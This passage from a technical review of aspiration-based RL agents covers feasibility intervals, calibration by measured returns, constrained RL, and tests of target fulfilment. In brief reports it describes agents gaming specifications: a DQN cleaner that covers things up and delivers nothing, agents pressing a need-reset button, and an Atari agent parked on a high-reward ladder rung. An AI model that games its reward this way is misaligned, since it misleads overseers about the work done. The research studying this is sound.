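Rescaling has the same property. Before the reading, the interval for the cost is [0, 5]. A rover with a target of 5 is at the top of this interval, so after the reading its target moves to the top of [0, 8] or [0, 2], and it enters tunnel A either way. The guarantee depends on a high expected cost in one case making up for a low one in the other. The user may not mind this for weekly apples, but it would be hard to defend for damage to the rover or to people.

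Ho and colleagues propose recursively constrained POMDPs, in which the limit applies again at every belief the agent reaches. The agent carries it forward by subtracting the expected cost of each step:

new limit = (old limit − expected cost of the step) / γ

The rover has incurred no cost before it chooses a tunnel, so its limit is still 5 after either reading. It now takes tunnel B if the sensor indicates rocks and tunnel A otherwise, for an average cost of 1. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets all the limits, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. They also prove that replanning later no longer conflicts with the original plan. On their benchmark problems, their algorithm earned rewards competitive with the standard formulation's and avoided the self-destructive behavior.

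However, this rule does not work for an exact target. It is the hard update with expected costs in place of actual ones, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the rover should incur an average cost of exactly 5 and keeps that target whatever the reading. After a reading of rocks, it can reach 5 by entering tunnel A five times out of eight. After a reading of no rocks, it can reach at most 2, so its overall average is 3.5 instead of 5.

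A designer therefore has to decide for each quantity whether the average must be exact or the agent must respect a limit after every observation. A recursive limit makes sense where an excess does harm, while rescaling suits quantities whose good and bad episodes cancel out. An agent with several quantities may need both, but no published algorithm seems to combine them.

### When a network's memory replaces the belief

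Practical agents usually rely on recurrent networks instead of exact beliefs. The network's memory is a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates after every observation, and the critics take this memory as input. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) formally defines the resulting mismatch. The policy can depend on the complete history, but the world model generates the next outcome from its memory alone, so a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in reality.

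The memory is harmless if it keeps everything in the history that helps to predict future rewards and observations. Otherwise, two histories with different beliefs can lead to the same memory, and the critics have to give both the same estimate.

Suppose the sun has spoiled one apple in every pack by the time the bus reaches the market, but the robot cannot tell until it gets home. Only good apples count. At the market, the robot's memory records where it is but not how it got there. If its critics learned mostly from trips on foot, they assign the market an interval of [3, 6], but the true interval after a bus trip is [2, 4]. With a target of 2.5, a robot that takes the bus aims for 3.75 good apples at the market and gets 2.5 on average. Since the bus arrives only two times out of three, the robot's overall average is 1.67. More training on the same trips would not help, because no single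 interval is right for both ways of arriving.

Forgetting also makes the estimates depend on the policy. A belief computed from the full history does not depend on how the agent would have acted in other situations, since the history already contains the actions it took. But if the robot's memory omits how it got to the market, the quality of apples it should expect there depends on how often it takes the bus. The reference policies and the final agent differ in such habits, so critics that are accurate for the reference policies can be wrong for the agent that uses them.

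Recent video world models are designed to retain more information from earlier frames. In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a memory that moves stored parts of the scene according to their predicted motion, instead of generating them anew at every step. They point out that earlier information can preserve the identity and layout of things that are no longer visible. Over 32 predicted frames, their images were closer to the real ones than those of rival models in robot manipulation, a 3D game and outdoor navigation. But a nearly perfect image can still lack the one detail that determines the return, such as the ball in Pong.

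An agent could instead keep its whole history as input, as a language model does with the text in its context. This discards no information before it reaches the critics, but they have to learn from limited data which parts of a long history matter.

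## Reaching a target by measuring returns and adjusting

Faulty critics, wrong probabilities and forgotten details all affect the returns an agent actually gets. A designer can therefore correct for them by running the agent many times, averaging its returns, and adjusting a setting until the average matches the target. This works for networks of any size, and its accuracy depends mainly on the number of episodes. The drawbacks depend on which setting the designer adjusts.

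### One coin toss per episode

Suppose a designer has two finished policies with measured average returns of 0.1 and 0.9. Before each episode, the agent picks one at random and follows it to the end. The probability of picking the higher-return policy comes from the formula in step 3 of the planning algorithm, applied once to the whole episode with measured averages instead of estimates. For a target of 0.5, it is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. The only remaining error comes from the measurements, and it does not grow with the number of steps. If the low policy's true average is 0.14, the agent averages 0.52 instead of 0.5. For d quantities, the designer needs d + 1 policies whose measured averages surround the target.

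The SatisfIA team uses this coin toss to prove that every target in the feasibility interval is achievable. The team then rejects the coin toss as unsafe, because an agent that used it to control the global temperature would cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

Blending the two policies into one does not remove this danger. Dima and colleagues point out that any policy with a memory, such as one that remembers a coin toss, has a memoryless counterpart that takes each action in each state just as often, and so has the same expected return. A designer could obtain this counterpart by training a network to imitate recorded episodes of the original policy, with the coin's result left out of its input. But if half of the original episodes ended in an ice age, half of the new ones will too.

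The objection is to the two policies rather than to the coin toss. If one policy imitates cautious people, the other imitates ambitious people, and both are harmless, then tossing a coin between them is also harmless. But the coin toss still makes the results vary more than necessary. If the target is three apples, a robot that tosses a coin between staying at home and buying two packs ends up with either no apples or six. With the step-by-step algorithm, it can walk to the market and buy one pack of three every time.

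### Tuning a setting that acts at every step

The designer can instead tune the fixed relative position λ of an LRA-DQN agent. In Dumas's example with two decisions, the average return is 20λ². Without knowing this formula, the designer can try a value, measure the average return, and keep halving the range that must contain the right value. For a target of 10, λ = 0.5 gives 5 and λ = 0.75 gives 11.25, so the right value is between them. The sixth try, at about 0.703, gives 9.9.

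Measurement noise slows this down. At λ = 0.5 the agent gets 20 in a quarter of its episodes and nothing in the rest, so an average over 300 episodes is still typically off by about 0.5. Longer tasks also need a more precise λ. If the agent must make ten such decisions to reach the 20, a target of 5 requires λ ≈ 0.87. Near that value, changing λ by 0.01 shifts the average by about 0.6, three times as much as with two decisions.

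Training takes more compute, because each λ needs its own critic and therefore its own training run. Separate runs may also differ for reasons other than the change in λ, and the search could easily settle on a wrong value if the curve is as noisy as the one for the empty grid.

A version that needs less compute, which the SatisfIA team also considered, keeps one trained maximizer and one trained minimizer and mixes their actions at every step with a fixed probability. The average return changes continuously with this probability, so every feasible target must have a probability that achieves it, but the team saw no practical way to compute it. Measuring returns and adjusting the probability solves that problem. The team also objected that the agent would take an extreme action at every step and would probably behave more erratically than one that tosses a single coin, and measuring returns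 doesn't change that.

### Shifting the starting aspiration

A designer who wants to keep aspiration propagation, and with it the free choice of candidate actions, can correct only the starting aspiration. For example, suppose a robot always goes by bus, and its critics estimate the bus interval as [2, 5] when it is actually [2, 4]. With a target of 2.5, the robot averages 2.33 apples, so the designer raises the starting aspiration by the missing 0.17. The average rises to 2.44. Each correction cuts the remaining error to a third, and the starting aspiration approaches 2.75, where the robot averages 2.5 apples.

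The same procedure can fail if the learned interval is too narrow. Suppose the interval is [2.5, 3.5] and the target is 2.5 apples. An aspiration of 2.5 yields 2 apples, so the designer raises it to 3. That yields 3 apples, so the designer lowers it to 2.5 again, and the cycle repeats forever. Correcting by only half the miss gives an aspiration of 2.75, which reaches the target. Each correction is also valid for only one target. The robot with the interval [2, 5] needs a shift of 0.25 for a target of 2.5, but 0.75 for a target of 3.5.

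The agent can also make a small correction after every episode. If E(k) is the starting aspiration in episode k, G(k) the return and η the step size, the rule is

E(k + 1) = E(k) + η ( target − G(k) )

*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) develops this idea for controllers that rely on imperfect predictions. It adjusts a single variable that makes the decisions more cautious or more aggressive, instead of attaching error margins to the predictions. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) gives the same update rule, with a permitted loss in place of the target and the observed loss in place of the return. The rule keeps the long-run average loss below a bound if some settings of the variable are cautious enough to bring the loss down.

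For a target, simple algebra shows why this works. Adding up the updates over K episodes and dividing by ηK gives

target − average return = ( E(K + 1) − E(1) ) / (ηK)

This equation holds however wrong the critics are. If η is 0.1 and the aspiration ends within 6 apples of where it began, the average over 600 trips is within 0.1 apples of the target. The critics only have to keep the aspiration from drifting away. When the aspiration rises above the learned interval, clipping makes the agent follow the upper reference policy, and the aspiration comes back down if that policy's true average is above the target. When it falls below the interval, the agent follows the lower reference policy, and the aspiration comes back up if that policy's true average is below the target. So the target must lie between the two policies' true averages, which is a much weaker requirement than calibrated values.

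With η = 1, this is the rule for the household that adds any shortfall in its reserve to each week's target. The guarantee applies to the whole series of episodes, in which shortfalls offset excesses. It does not cover the average that any one starting aspiration would give if the designer stopped adjusting.

### Putting a price on the miss

Constrained reinforcement learning makes the adjustment during training. The agent maximizes its reward minus w times the cost, where w is a Lagrange multiplier, which works like a price. The training procedure regularly compares the average cost with the limit and updates the price:

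w ← max( 0, w + η ( average cost − limit ) )

When a quantity exceeds its limit, the penalty weight on it increases and the agent learns to reduce that quantity. To keep a quantity within a range, the designer sets an upper and a lower limit, each with its own penalty weight.

The average cost can be estimated by a critic or measured in real episodes. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), the critic was too biased for the agent to learn safe policies, and a standard remedy for biased critics did not help. Setting the cost penalty from the real cost of each training episode worked, as long as the penalty changed slowly enough. The policy still used the critic to find the direction of improvement, where errors in the size of the critic's estimates do less harm. This is good evidence that measurement can make up for a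 badly calibrated critic.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward, tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The usual rule adds up past errors, so the multiplier keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, and by then the multiplier is too high. They add one term for the current error and another for how fast the cost is changing, which dampens the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes both rules and reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation. The designer still has to tune such rules. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation and a low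 one slows learning.

Oscillation also weakens the theoretical guarantees. The usual proofs cover an agent that picks at random from all the policies in the training run, but developers normally deploy only the last one. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, warn that any one of these policies may violate the limits badly. They prove a guarantee for one final policy by rewarding the agent for randomness in its actions. The number of policy updates needed grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many updates. Their proof covers policies stored as tables or computed as simple functions of given features, but not deep networks.

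If there is no other reward to maximize, this approach looks for the most random policy that stays within the limits. This policy should be less extreme than tossing a coin to choose between a maximizer and a minimizer, although random actions can be dangerous too.

### Targets for several quantities at once

Limits with prices define a box-shaped target. For any convex target set, there is the method to which Dima and colleagues compare their own. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, treat the problem as a game. One player chooses a weight for each quantity, so as to expose the current miss. The other runs ordinary reinforcement learning with the weighted sum as its reward. After T rounds, the agent draws one of the T resulting policies at random for each episode, and the distance between its average returns and the target set exceeds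 the smallest achievable distance by at most

( B / (1 − γ) + ε₁ ) / √T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

Here B limits the size of the measurements in one step, ε₀ is how far each learning run falls short of the best policy, and ε₁ is the error in measuring a policy's averages. More rounds shrink only the first term. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, it takes about 10,000 rounds to bring this term down to 1, on a scale where totals can reach 100. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) removes a factor that grows with the square root of the number of constraints by bounding the largest single violation instead of the overall distance.

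A deep network's shortfall ε₀ is usually unknown, which would make the bound useless. But if the target is achievable, each learning run only needs to find a policy whose weighted return passes a known threshold, even if it isn't the best policy. The procedure can check this by averaging recent episodes. If a run never passes its threshold, the procedure labels the target "empirically infeasible", although the network may simply have learned badly. The guarantee therefore still holds with neural networks whenever every run passes its threshold.

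Stopping early also makes the method milder. With a single quantity, a weight can only push it up or down, so a version that always trains to the best response alternates between maximizing and minimizing the quantity. It ends up choosing between the two at random, which SatisfIA rejects. A run that stops at the threshold may be only slightly above or below the target, but nothing prevents it from finding an exploit on the way.

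In a small experiment, a simulated rover crossed a grid with rocks, and one move in twenty was random. The target allowed at most a 20% chance of hitting a rock, with early collisions weighted slightly more, and required a minimum reward. The policies were networks with 8,704 parameters. Over 25 runs, the method met both requirements after about 8,000 steps in the environment, far sooner than the bound suggests. It used earlier policies as starting points for new ones. It could also enforce an even spread of visits across part of the grid. If the measured averages of the saved policies already surround a new target, the designer can meet it by changing only the mixing probabilities.

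### Adjusting prices after training

The weight an agent places on cost can keep changing after training has ended. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with fixed parameters that adapts to a new task by taking its earlier episodes as input. An additional output predicts the immediate cost of each action. The method multiplies each action's probability by a factor that decreases as the predicted cost times the weight increases, and it updates the weight after every episode using the measured cost.

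Adjusting the price, rather than fixing it at zero, lowered the share of episodes over budget in all five simulated environments. In Ant, a walking robot, the share fell from 21% to 18.4%. But the average excess over all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23, because the remaining violations were larger. The method does not guarantee that the agent keeps to its budget. It predicts only the cost of the next step, so an action with a low predicted cost may lead to high costs later. The price also starts at zero, so it has no effect in the first episode.

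Some designers want a limit to hold in every state, not just on average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that sets a separate penalty weight for each state, and reports safe policies with high returns on eight tasks. But there are too many states to measure an average for each one, so such a method again has to rely on learned estimates.

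### Policies that take the target as input

A Decision Transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the recent history and the return still to come. The user then asks for a return, and the program subtracts each reward from the request as it arrives, as in the hard update. In environments with chance events this can miss the target badly, because the network does not separate returns due to good actions from returns due to luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which one action always returns 1 and a gamble returns 1 half the time but −2.5 on average. A third of the recorded episodes that ended with 1 were lucky gambles, so an agent asked for 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. The paper's remedy is to group episodes by what the agent did and train on each group's average return.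 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that asking for a high return favours actions with a chance of a very high result over those with a high average. Accuracy has improved in nearly deterministic simulations, where *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports a typical error of 9.0 points, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, against 21.4 for the original Decision Transformer. On the best of its nine datasets the error was 1.2. A user can also measure the return each request produces and correct the request, but only if the policy responds to requests. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) found that the original network gives them very little weight.

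### Comparison with step-by-step propagation

| Method | Guarantee | Where it holds | Extreme behavior | Cost of a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss per episode | Right average, up to measurement error | From the start only | Likely, unless both policies are mild | A new probability |
| Tuned λ | Right average, up to measurement error | From the start only | Possible when λ is near 0 or 1 | A new search, with a training run per try |
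| Shifted aspiration | Right average over a long series of episodes, if the reference policies lie on either side of the target | From the start only | Depends on the reference policies and candidate actions | More episodes, no training |
| Multipliers and convex constraints | Right average for a mixture of policies, up to learning and measurement error | From the start only | Likely with full maximization, less so with early stopping | More training, unless saved policies surround the target |
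| Policies that take the target as input | None in environments with chance events | Nowhere in general | Usually close to the recorded behavior | None, apart from checking the result |
| Rescaling with exact values | Right average | From every state | Depends on the reference policies and candidate actions | None |

The third column matters when someone wants to check on the agent during an episode. With rescaling and exact values, the current aspiration equals the expected return from that point on. An agent that tossed a coin at the start will average either 0.1 or 0.9, so its target of 0.5 no longer describes what it will do. A shifted aspiration still gives a number for every state, but that number may be wrong, because the correction only makes the errors cancel out over the whole episode.

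Shifting the aspiration nevertheless looks like the best compromise for a learning agent. It keeps the choice of ordinary actions, needs no new training and works even with badly calibrated critics. Nobody seems to have tested it on a deep aspiration-based agent.

### Where measurement fails

Rare events are the hardest case. Suppose one episode in 10,000 ends in an accident with a return of −10,000, which lowers the true average by 1. Nine out of ten tests of 1,000 episodes will include no accident, and the designer will then overestimate the average by 1. If a test includes one accident, the measured average drops by 10, and the designer corrects far too much. Critics trained on the same episodes would have the same problem. A world model could do better if it also drew on other sources, such as accident statistics.

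Measurements also go out of date. If the bus becomes less reliable, a robot with a fixed correction will bring home too few apples until somebody measures again. Correcting after every episode lets the robot adapt without a new round of measurements, but slowly. If the average return rises one for one with the aspiration and η is 0.1, a sudden miss takes about 22 episodes to shrink by 90%. A larger η speeds this up but makes the agent react more to random variation in returns.

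If an agent performs a task only once, it has no series of episodes to average, and trying out an upper reference policy may itself do the damage that the target was meant to prevent. The designer can measure returns in a simulator instead, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator, and learned simulators often predict too many successes. The step-by-step guarantee also concerns an average and depends on a model, so it does not make a single attempt safe. But the step-by-step method lets the agent compute the range of achievable averages, and reject an impossible target, before it acts.

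## Testing whether a larger agent meets its target

Measuring an agent's returns can help correct it, and for a large neural network it is also the only way to find out whether the agent meets its targets. SatisfIA has not published a standard test, but researchers working on Decision Transformers and similar networks, which take a requested return as input, have developed parts of such a test.

### Sweeping the targets

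The tester chooses, say, eleven targets spread evenly from the lowest achievable return to the highest. The agent runs many episodes for each target, and the tester plots the average return against the target. If the agent meets every target, the plot is a diagonal line.

Yang and Zhang drew such curves for several existing networks, spacing the requests 100 points apart and running 30 episodes per request. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the networks hardly responded to changes in the request, so their curves were nearly flat.

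The slope also helps to find the fault. Rescaling places the target at a relative position in the estimated interval, and the agent ends up at the same relative position in the true one. For a single action, the slope is therefore the true width divided by the estimated width. The true interval for the apple robot's bus ride is [2, 4]. If the critics estimate [1, 5], the slope is 2/4, and raising the target by one apple yields only half an apple more. If they estimate [2.5, 3.5], the slope is 2, and the same increase yields two more apples.

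The two errors cancel if the tester averages the misses over all targets. With the estimate [1, 5], targets of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 give misses of +0.25, 0 and −0.25, which average to zero. The tester should report the absolute error for each target, as Tanaka and colleagues do, and also the largest of these errors.

Checking that higher targets bring higher returns isn't enough either, because returns can rise steadily with the target and still be far from it. Yang and Zhang's training method adds a penalty only when a higher target leads to an action that the critic values less. This helps put the targets in the right order, but the agent has to learn from the recorded data how large a return each target should produce.

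A few of the test targets should lie outside the achievable range. An aspiration-based agent can report that such a target is infeasible. If it doesn't, it falls back on the nearest reference policy. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealized conditions, their agent becomes a maximizer as the request grows without limit, so a user who asks it for far too much would get the maximizing behavior that a target is supposed to prevent.

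### How many episodes

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation σ of 0.3, and the tester wants to know the average to within h = 0.02 with 95% confidence. The number of episodes is

n = (1.96 × σ / h)² = (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.02)² = 29.4² ≈ 865

With 30 episodes, the margin would be about 0.11, which is small enough to detect a flat curve but too large to detect a miss of 0.05. The number of episodes needed also depends on how the agent behaves. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between a policy that always returns 0.1 and one that always returns 0.9, its returns have a standard deviation of 0.4, so it needs 1,537 episodes for a margin of 0.02.

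Testing eleven targets at 865 episodes each takes 9,515 episodes. However, if each estimate independently has a 5% chance of being off by more than its margin, there is a 43% chance that at least one is. To be 95% confident in the whole curve, the tester needs about 1,800 episodes per target, or 20,000 in all. Running that many is easy in a gridworld but very hard on a real robot.

The tester should also decide beforehand how large a miss is acceptable. If the limit is 0.05 and the margin is 0.02, the agent passes only if its measured miss is at most 0.03. Finding no significant difference from the target is weak evidence that the agent meets it, since a test with very few episodes will almost never detect one.

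All these episodes come from one trained agent, and another training run may turn out quite differently. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained 20 agents on a gridworld task that requires fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. The agents differed only in their random seeds, and with the task reward alone, 11 of the 20 learned to solve the task. A claim about a method therefore needs several training runs, with a separate curve for each.

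### Other starting points and a changed environment

An average over different starting positions can hide large misses. *AlphaDDA* (Fujita, 2022) tested a program that tries to match its opponent's strength. In 100 games of Othello against one opponent, the program won 59 and lost 39, which looks fairly balanced. But it won 45 of its 50 games moving first and lost 35 of its 50 moving second.

With exact values, rescaling keeps the average return equal to the agent's current aspiration from every state, so tests should also start in the middle of episodes. In a simulator, the tester can save a state together with the agent's aspiration at that point, run many continuations, and compare their average return with that aspiration. An agent that tosses a coin at the start can pass a test from the starting state but will fail this one.

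Saving states is not always possible. A less demanding check uses ordinary episodes. The tester picks a time step, groups the episodes by the agent's aspiration at that step, and compares each group's average aspiration with the average return that followed.

Finally, the tester changes the environment without retraining the agent, for instance by making the bus less reliable, and repeats the sweep. If the agent corrects its starting aspiration after every episode, the tester counts how many episodes the agent needs to get back within the acceptable limit.

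### Whether meeting the target reduces harm

An agent can pass all these tests and still do damage, because the tests only measure the return. To find out whether a target makes the agent safer, the tester needs an environment with a measured reward, which the agent receives, and an intended reward, which only the tester sees.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) provides a small example of two agents that would score the same on a test of target fulfilment but differ in intended return. A DQN agent trained only on the measured reward reached a measured return of 23 and an intended return of 0. It twice used an action that covers things up, and it delivered nothing. A second agent, trained with an added constraint, also reached a measured return of 23 but had an intended return of 2.

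The tester needs to compare the aspiration-based agent with both an ordinary maximizer and an early-stopped one, whose training ends as soon as its average measured return reaches the target. The ordinary maximizer is not enough because an agent that collects less measured reward may do less damage simply by doing less. The early-stopped maximizer has the same measured return as the aspiration-based agent, so the tester can compare their intended returns. If the aspiration-based agent's intended return is no higher, aspiration propagation has added nothing to safety in that environment. Running the aspiration-based agent twice, once with random candidate actions and once with candidates chosen by safety criteria, would show whether the freedom to choose actions helps.

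Metoyer's experiments suggest an environment in which low targets are riskier than high ones. The agent has three "needs" that grow over time, and it earns reward for relieving them in addition to the task reward. It can earn at most 0.75 per episode from relief. Some agents also had a button that resets all the needs at once. Only 2 of 80 agents with the button learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

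These agents were ordinary maximizers, and they would have earned more by solving the task than by pressing the button instead. On the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, solving the task always earned more than 0.75, and the best solutions found included one or two button presses. The agents failed because they did not learn this. Bounding the reward therefore did not keep them on the task, but a penalty of 0.1 per press did in every run.

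An aspiration-based agent with a target of 0.7 for the combined reward could meet it by using the button and never touching the door. A target of 1 would force the agent to solve the task in at least a quarter of episodes, because an episode earns at most 0.75 without a solution and at most 1.75 with one. Testing only one target would therefore be misleading about how safe the agent is.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes agents that played Atari games using a reward that a network had learned to predict. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. An agent with a moderate target for the same learned reward might stay there for less time and still never fetch the key.

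### From gridworlds to robots

A miss in a complicated environment can have many causes. It is easier to find the cause if each new environment removes one more of the assumptions behind the proof:

| Environment | Assumption it removes | What the tester can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Small gridworld with chance events and learned critics | The agent knows the exact values | The exact values, by backward induction |
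| Gridworld in which the agent sees only nearby squares | The agent observes the state | The true state, which the simulator knows |
| Atari-type games | The states are few enough to list | Average returns from saved states |
| Continuous control of simulated robots | The agent can examine every action | Average returns from saved states |

Testing should start with chance events, because the weaknesses of the hard update and of policies that count on luck don't show in a deterministic environment. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) also reviews this problem. The first gridworld should contain one large random event that the agent cannot make up for later. The three environments of the 2023 experiments had no such event.

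Metoyer's key-and-door task would suit the second step, since its agents see only a 7-by-7 area in front of them. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so the tester has to add randomness, for example by making the game repeat the agent's previous action with some probability.

In continuous control, an action is a list of numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The agent can't compute an action-aspiration for every possible action, but it can for a random sample. If the upper and lower reference policies are deterministic and the sample includes the actions they would take, the agent will always find one candidate on each side of any target within its learned interval. The argument is the same as in the planning algorithm.

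The table is not necessarily ordered by difficulty. Tanaka and colleagues' network had 44.6% as much error as the original Decision Transformer in continuous control, but 65.5% as much in Atari games. They suspect that the long delays between actions and rewards make Atari returns harder to model.

### Aspirations that guide exploration

Several deep-learning papers use the word "aspiration" in environments beyond gridworlds, but for a different purpose. Researchers at Tokyo Denki University have developed risk-sensitive satisficing (RS), a rule for deciding when to explore. Each action gets the score

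score(a) = (share of past trials spent on a) × (average reward of a − aspiration)

and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the aspiration is 0.6, and the agent has tried action A 80 times and action B 20 times. If A has paid 0.5 on average and B 0.4, their scores are −0.08 and −0.04. The agent chooses B, which looks worse but which it knows less well. If A has paid 0.7 and B 0.9, the scores are 0.08 and 0.06, and the agent stays with A. It then averages 0.7, which counts as a success here, although an agent with a target of 0.6 would have missed by 0.1.

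Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, combined RS with DQN. A network estimates the action values, and the agent estimates how familiar an action is by comparing the present state with typical states in which it took that action before. The designer sets one overall aspiration, from which the agent computes an aspiration for each state:

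aspiration(s) = β × overall aspiration + (1 − β) × highest Q(s, a)

Here β is the fraction by which the average return over recent episodes falls short of the overall aspiration. With an aspiration of 195 and a recent average of 156, β is 0.2. Once the average reaches 195, β is zero and the state's aspiration equals its highest action value, so the agent favors the action that looks best, as a maximizer would.

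The motion-control task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and gets one point per step for up to 200 steps. In the navigation task, the agent moved down a pyramid with 49 end states, only one of which held a reward. Over 100 simulations, the method earned higher returns than ordinary DQN in CartPole, and in the navigation task when the rewarded state was hard to reach. But the CartPole aspiration was 195 out of a possible 200, and the navigation aspiration of 1 was apparently the full reward. Neither task shows what the agent would do with a target of 100 steps, though by design it would accept any result above that target.

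*Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) uses a network to predict each action's reward from a list of features, and sets the aspiration to 0.65. The method had lower regret than its competitors on an artificial dataset and on sensor data from the space shuttle. Regret is the total reward lost by not always taking the best action, so it penalizes an agent for stopping at its target when a better action is available.

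In the shuttle data, about 80% of the cases belong to one class. If a correct classification earns 1 and a wrong one 0, an agent that averaged exactly 0.65 over 10,000 steps would have a regret of about 3,500. Always guessing the most common class would give a regret of only about 2,000. An agent that met its target perfectly would therefore do worse than this constant guess on regret, the measure on which this method did best.

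Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, explain why RS explores as it does. Adding the aspiration to every score changes no decision, and it turns the score into a weighted average:

estimate(a) = (1 − share of trials) × aspiration + share of trials × average reward

The agent in effect assumes that an unfamiliar action yields exactly the aspiration until experience outweighs that assumption. When it stops trying an action, its estimate for that action moves back towards the aspiration, even though the agent hasn't forgotten any of its experience.

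Another experiment tested an aspiration that no action could reach. In 1,000 simulations with eight slot-machine arms and an aspiration of 1, the agent never stopped exploring, and its regret grew at a constant rate. Lowering the aspiration in response to the observed rewards reduced the regret. An agent with accurate feasibility intervals would detect that the aspiration was unreachable before it acted.

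### Aspirations to surpass

Imitation learning trains an agent on recorded demonstrations. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, start from Simon's idea that people often settle for behavior that is good enough. On this view, each demonstration stays within the demonstrator's unknown limits on several costs. In a lunar landing game, these costs include speed and distance from the landing pad. An agent that does at least as well as the demonstration on every cost will satisfy the demonstrator, whatever the limits are.

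Training therefore penalizes the agent for every cost on which it fails to beat a demonstration by a margin. In the landing game, the demonstrations that Shah and colleagues held back for testing had an average return of 113, and their agent averaged 268. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, the demonstrations averaged 858 and the agent 1,470. When human players provided the demonstrations for the landing game, the players averaged 173, the agent averaged 193, and all the older methods had negative averages.

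These are good results for imitation, but an agent trying to hit the demonstrators' average would have missed it by 155, 612 and 20. The aspiration is a minimum standard that the agent tries to exceed. Shah and colleagues reject feature matching, which comes closer to target fulfilment because it makes the agent's average costs equal the demonstrators'. They object that it satisfies people only on average, and a demonstrator's standards may change from one occasion to the next. The same objection applies to an aspiration-based agent whenever every episode has to be acceptable.

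They also give an example that supports setting targets for several quantities. An older method kept the CartPole pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators had. A target range for the sideways movement would rule this out.

### Game programs that try not to win

Programs that adjust their strength to their opponent come closer, because they treat winning too easily as an error. AlphaDDA starts from a trained AlphaZero, which combines a network that predicts the winner with a search through possible moves. The more confidently the network predicts a win, the more the program weakens itself. Fujita tested three versions. AlphaDDA1 searches fewer positions, AlphaDDA2 randomly switches off parts of the network, and AlphaDDA3 looks for moves that offset the predicted advantage.

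In Connect4, AlphaDDA1 drew 96 of 100 games against the full AlphaZero and split its games with a much weaker search program 46 to 54. But it won 98 of 100 games against a player that moved at random, because even its weakest setting was too strong. AlphaDDA3 was about even with the random player but lost nearly every game against the search programs. Fujita explains that AlphaDDA3 gives away its advantage early and can't recover it in the endgame.

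The program has something like a feasibility interval, and the lower end is the result it gets at its weakest setting. It does not compute this interval, and it relies on the network predicting accurately. Fujita chose the settings by having the program play five opponents and keeping the settings that best balanced wins and losses, so part of its success comes from this tuning. Its results were mixed against three other opponents that were not used for tuning.

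Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Minibal*, avoid such tuning. Their program searches for the line of play whose predicted result is closest to a draw, assuming that the opponent tries to win. They tested two versions on seven board games, including chess and Chinese chess, with strong networks against weak ones. The gain counts a win as +100, a draw as 0 and a loss as −100:

| Program | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average gain |
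|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, which tries to win | 94.8% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 92.7 |
| Aims as close to zero as possible | 1.2% | 30.1% | 69.5% | −69.0 |
| Aims just above zero | 21.5% | 54.1% | 24.4% | −3.0 |

The version that aims for exactly zero accepts slightly losing positions as readily as slightly winning ones. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that this gives weaker opponents many chances to win. This version usually loses by a narrow margin, so it stays fairly close to its target in points but misses it badly in wins and losses. A designer has to decide whether the target refers to points or to wins and losses.

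The version that aims just above zero averages almost exactly zero because it tries to win narrowly and fails often enough to cancel out its wins. Against a much weaker opponent, its failures no longer offset its wins and the average gain rose to 38, still well below the 100 that ordinary search scored. A sweep should therefore include a changed environment. A shorter search could bring the gain back to zero, but that would again be a correction based on measurement. Both programs also aim only for an even game, so there is no curve to plot.

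### No large demonstration so far

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have shown a large neural agent that computes feasibility intervals, propagates an aspiration through them and meets targets across the whole range. DηN met most of its requests in Pong but did not compute such intervals. Yang and Zhang's network works well in simulations with little randomness, and the board-game programs aim only for a draw.

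This may be due more to limited resources than to failed attempts. SatisfIA's volunteers work part-time. According to its website, the project typically uses gridworlds as test environments and is looking for funding.

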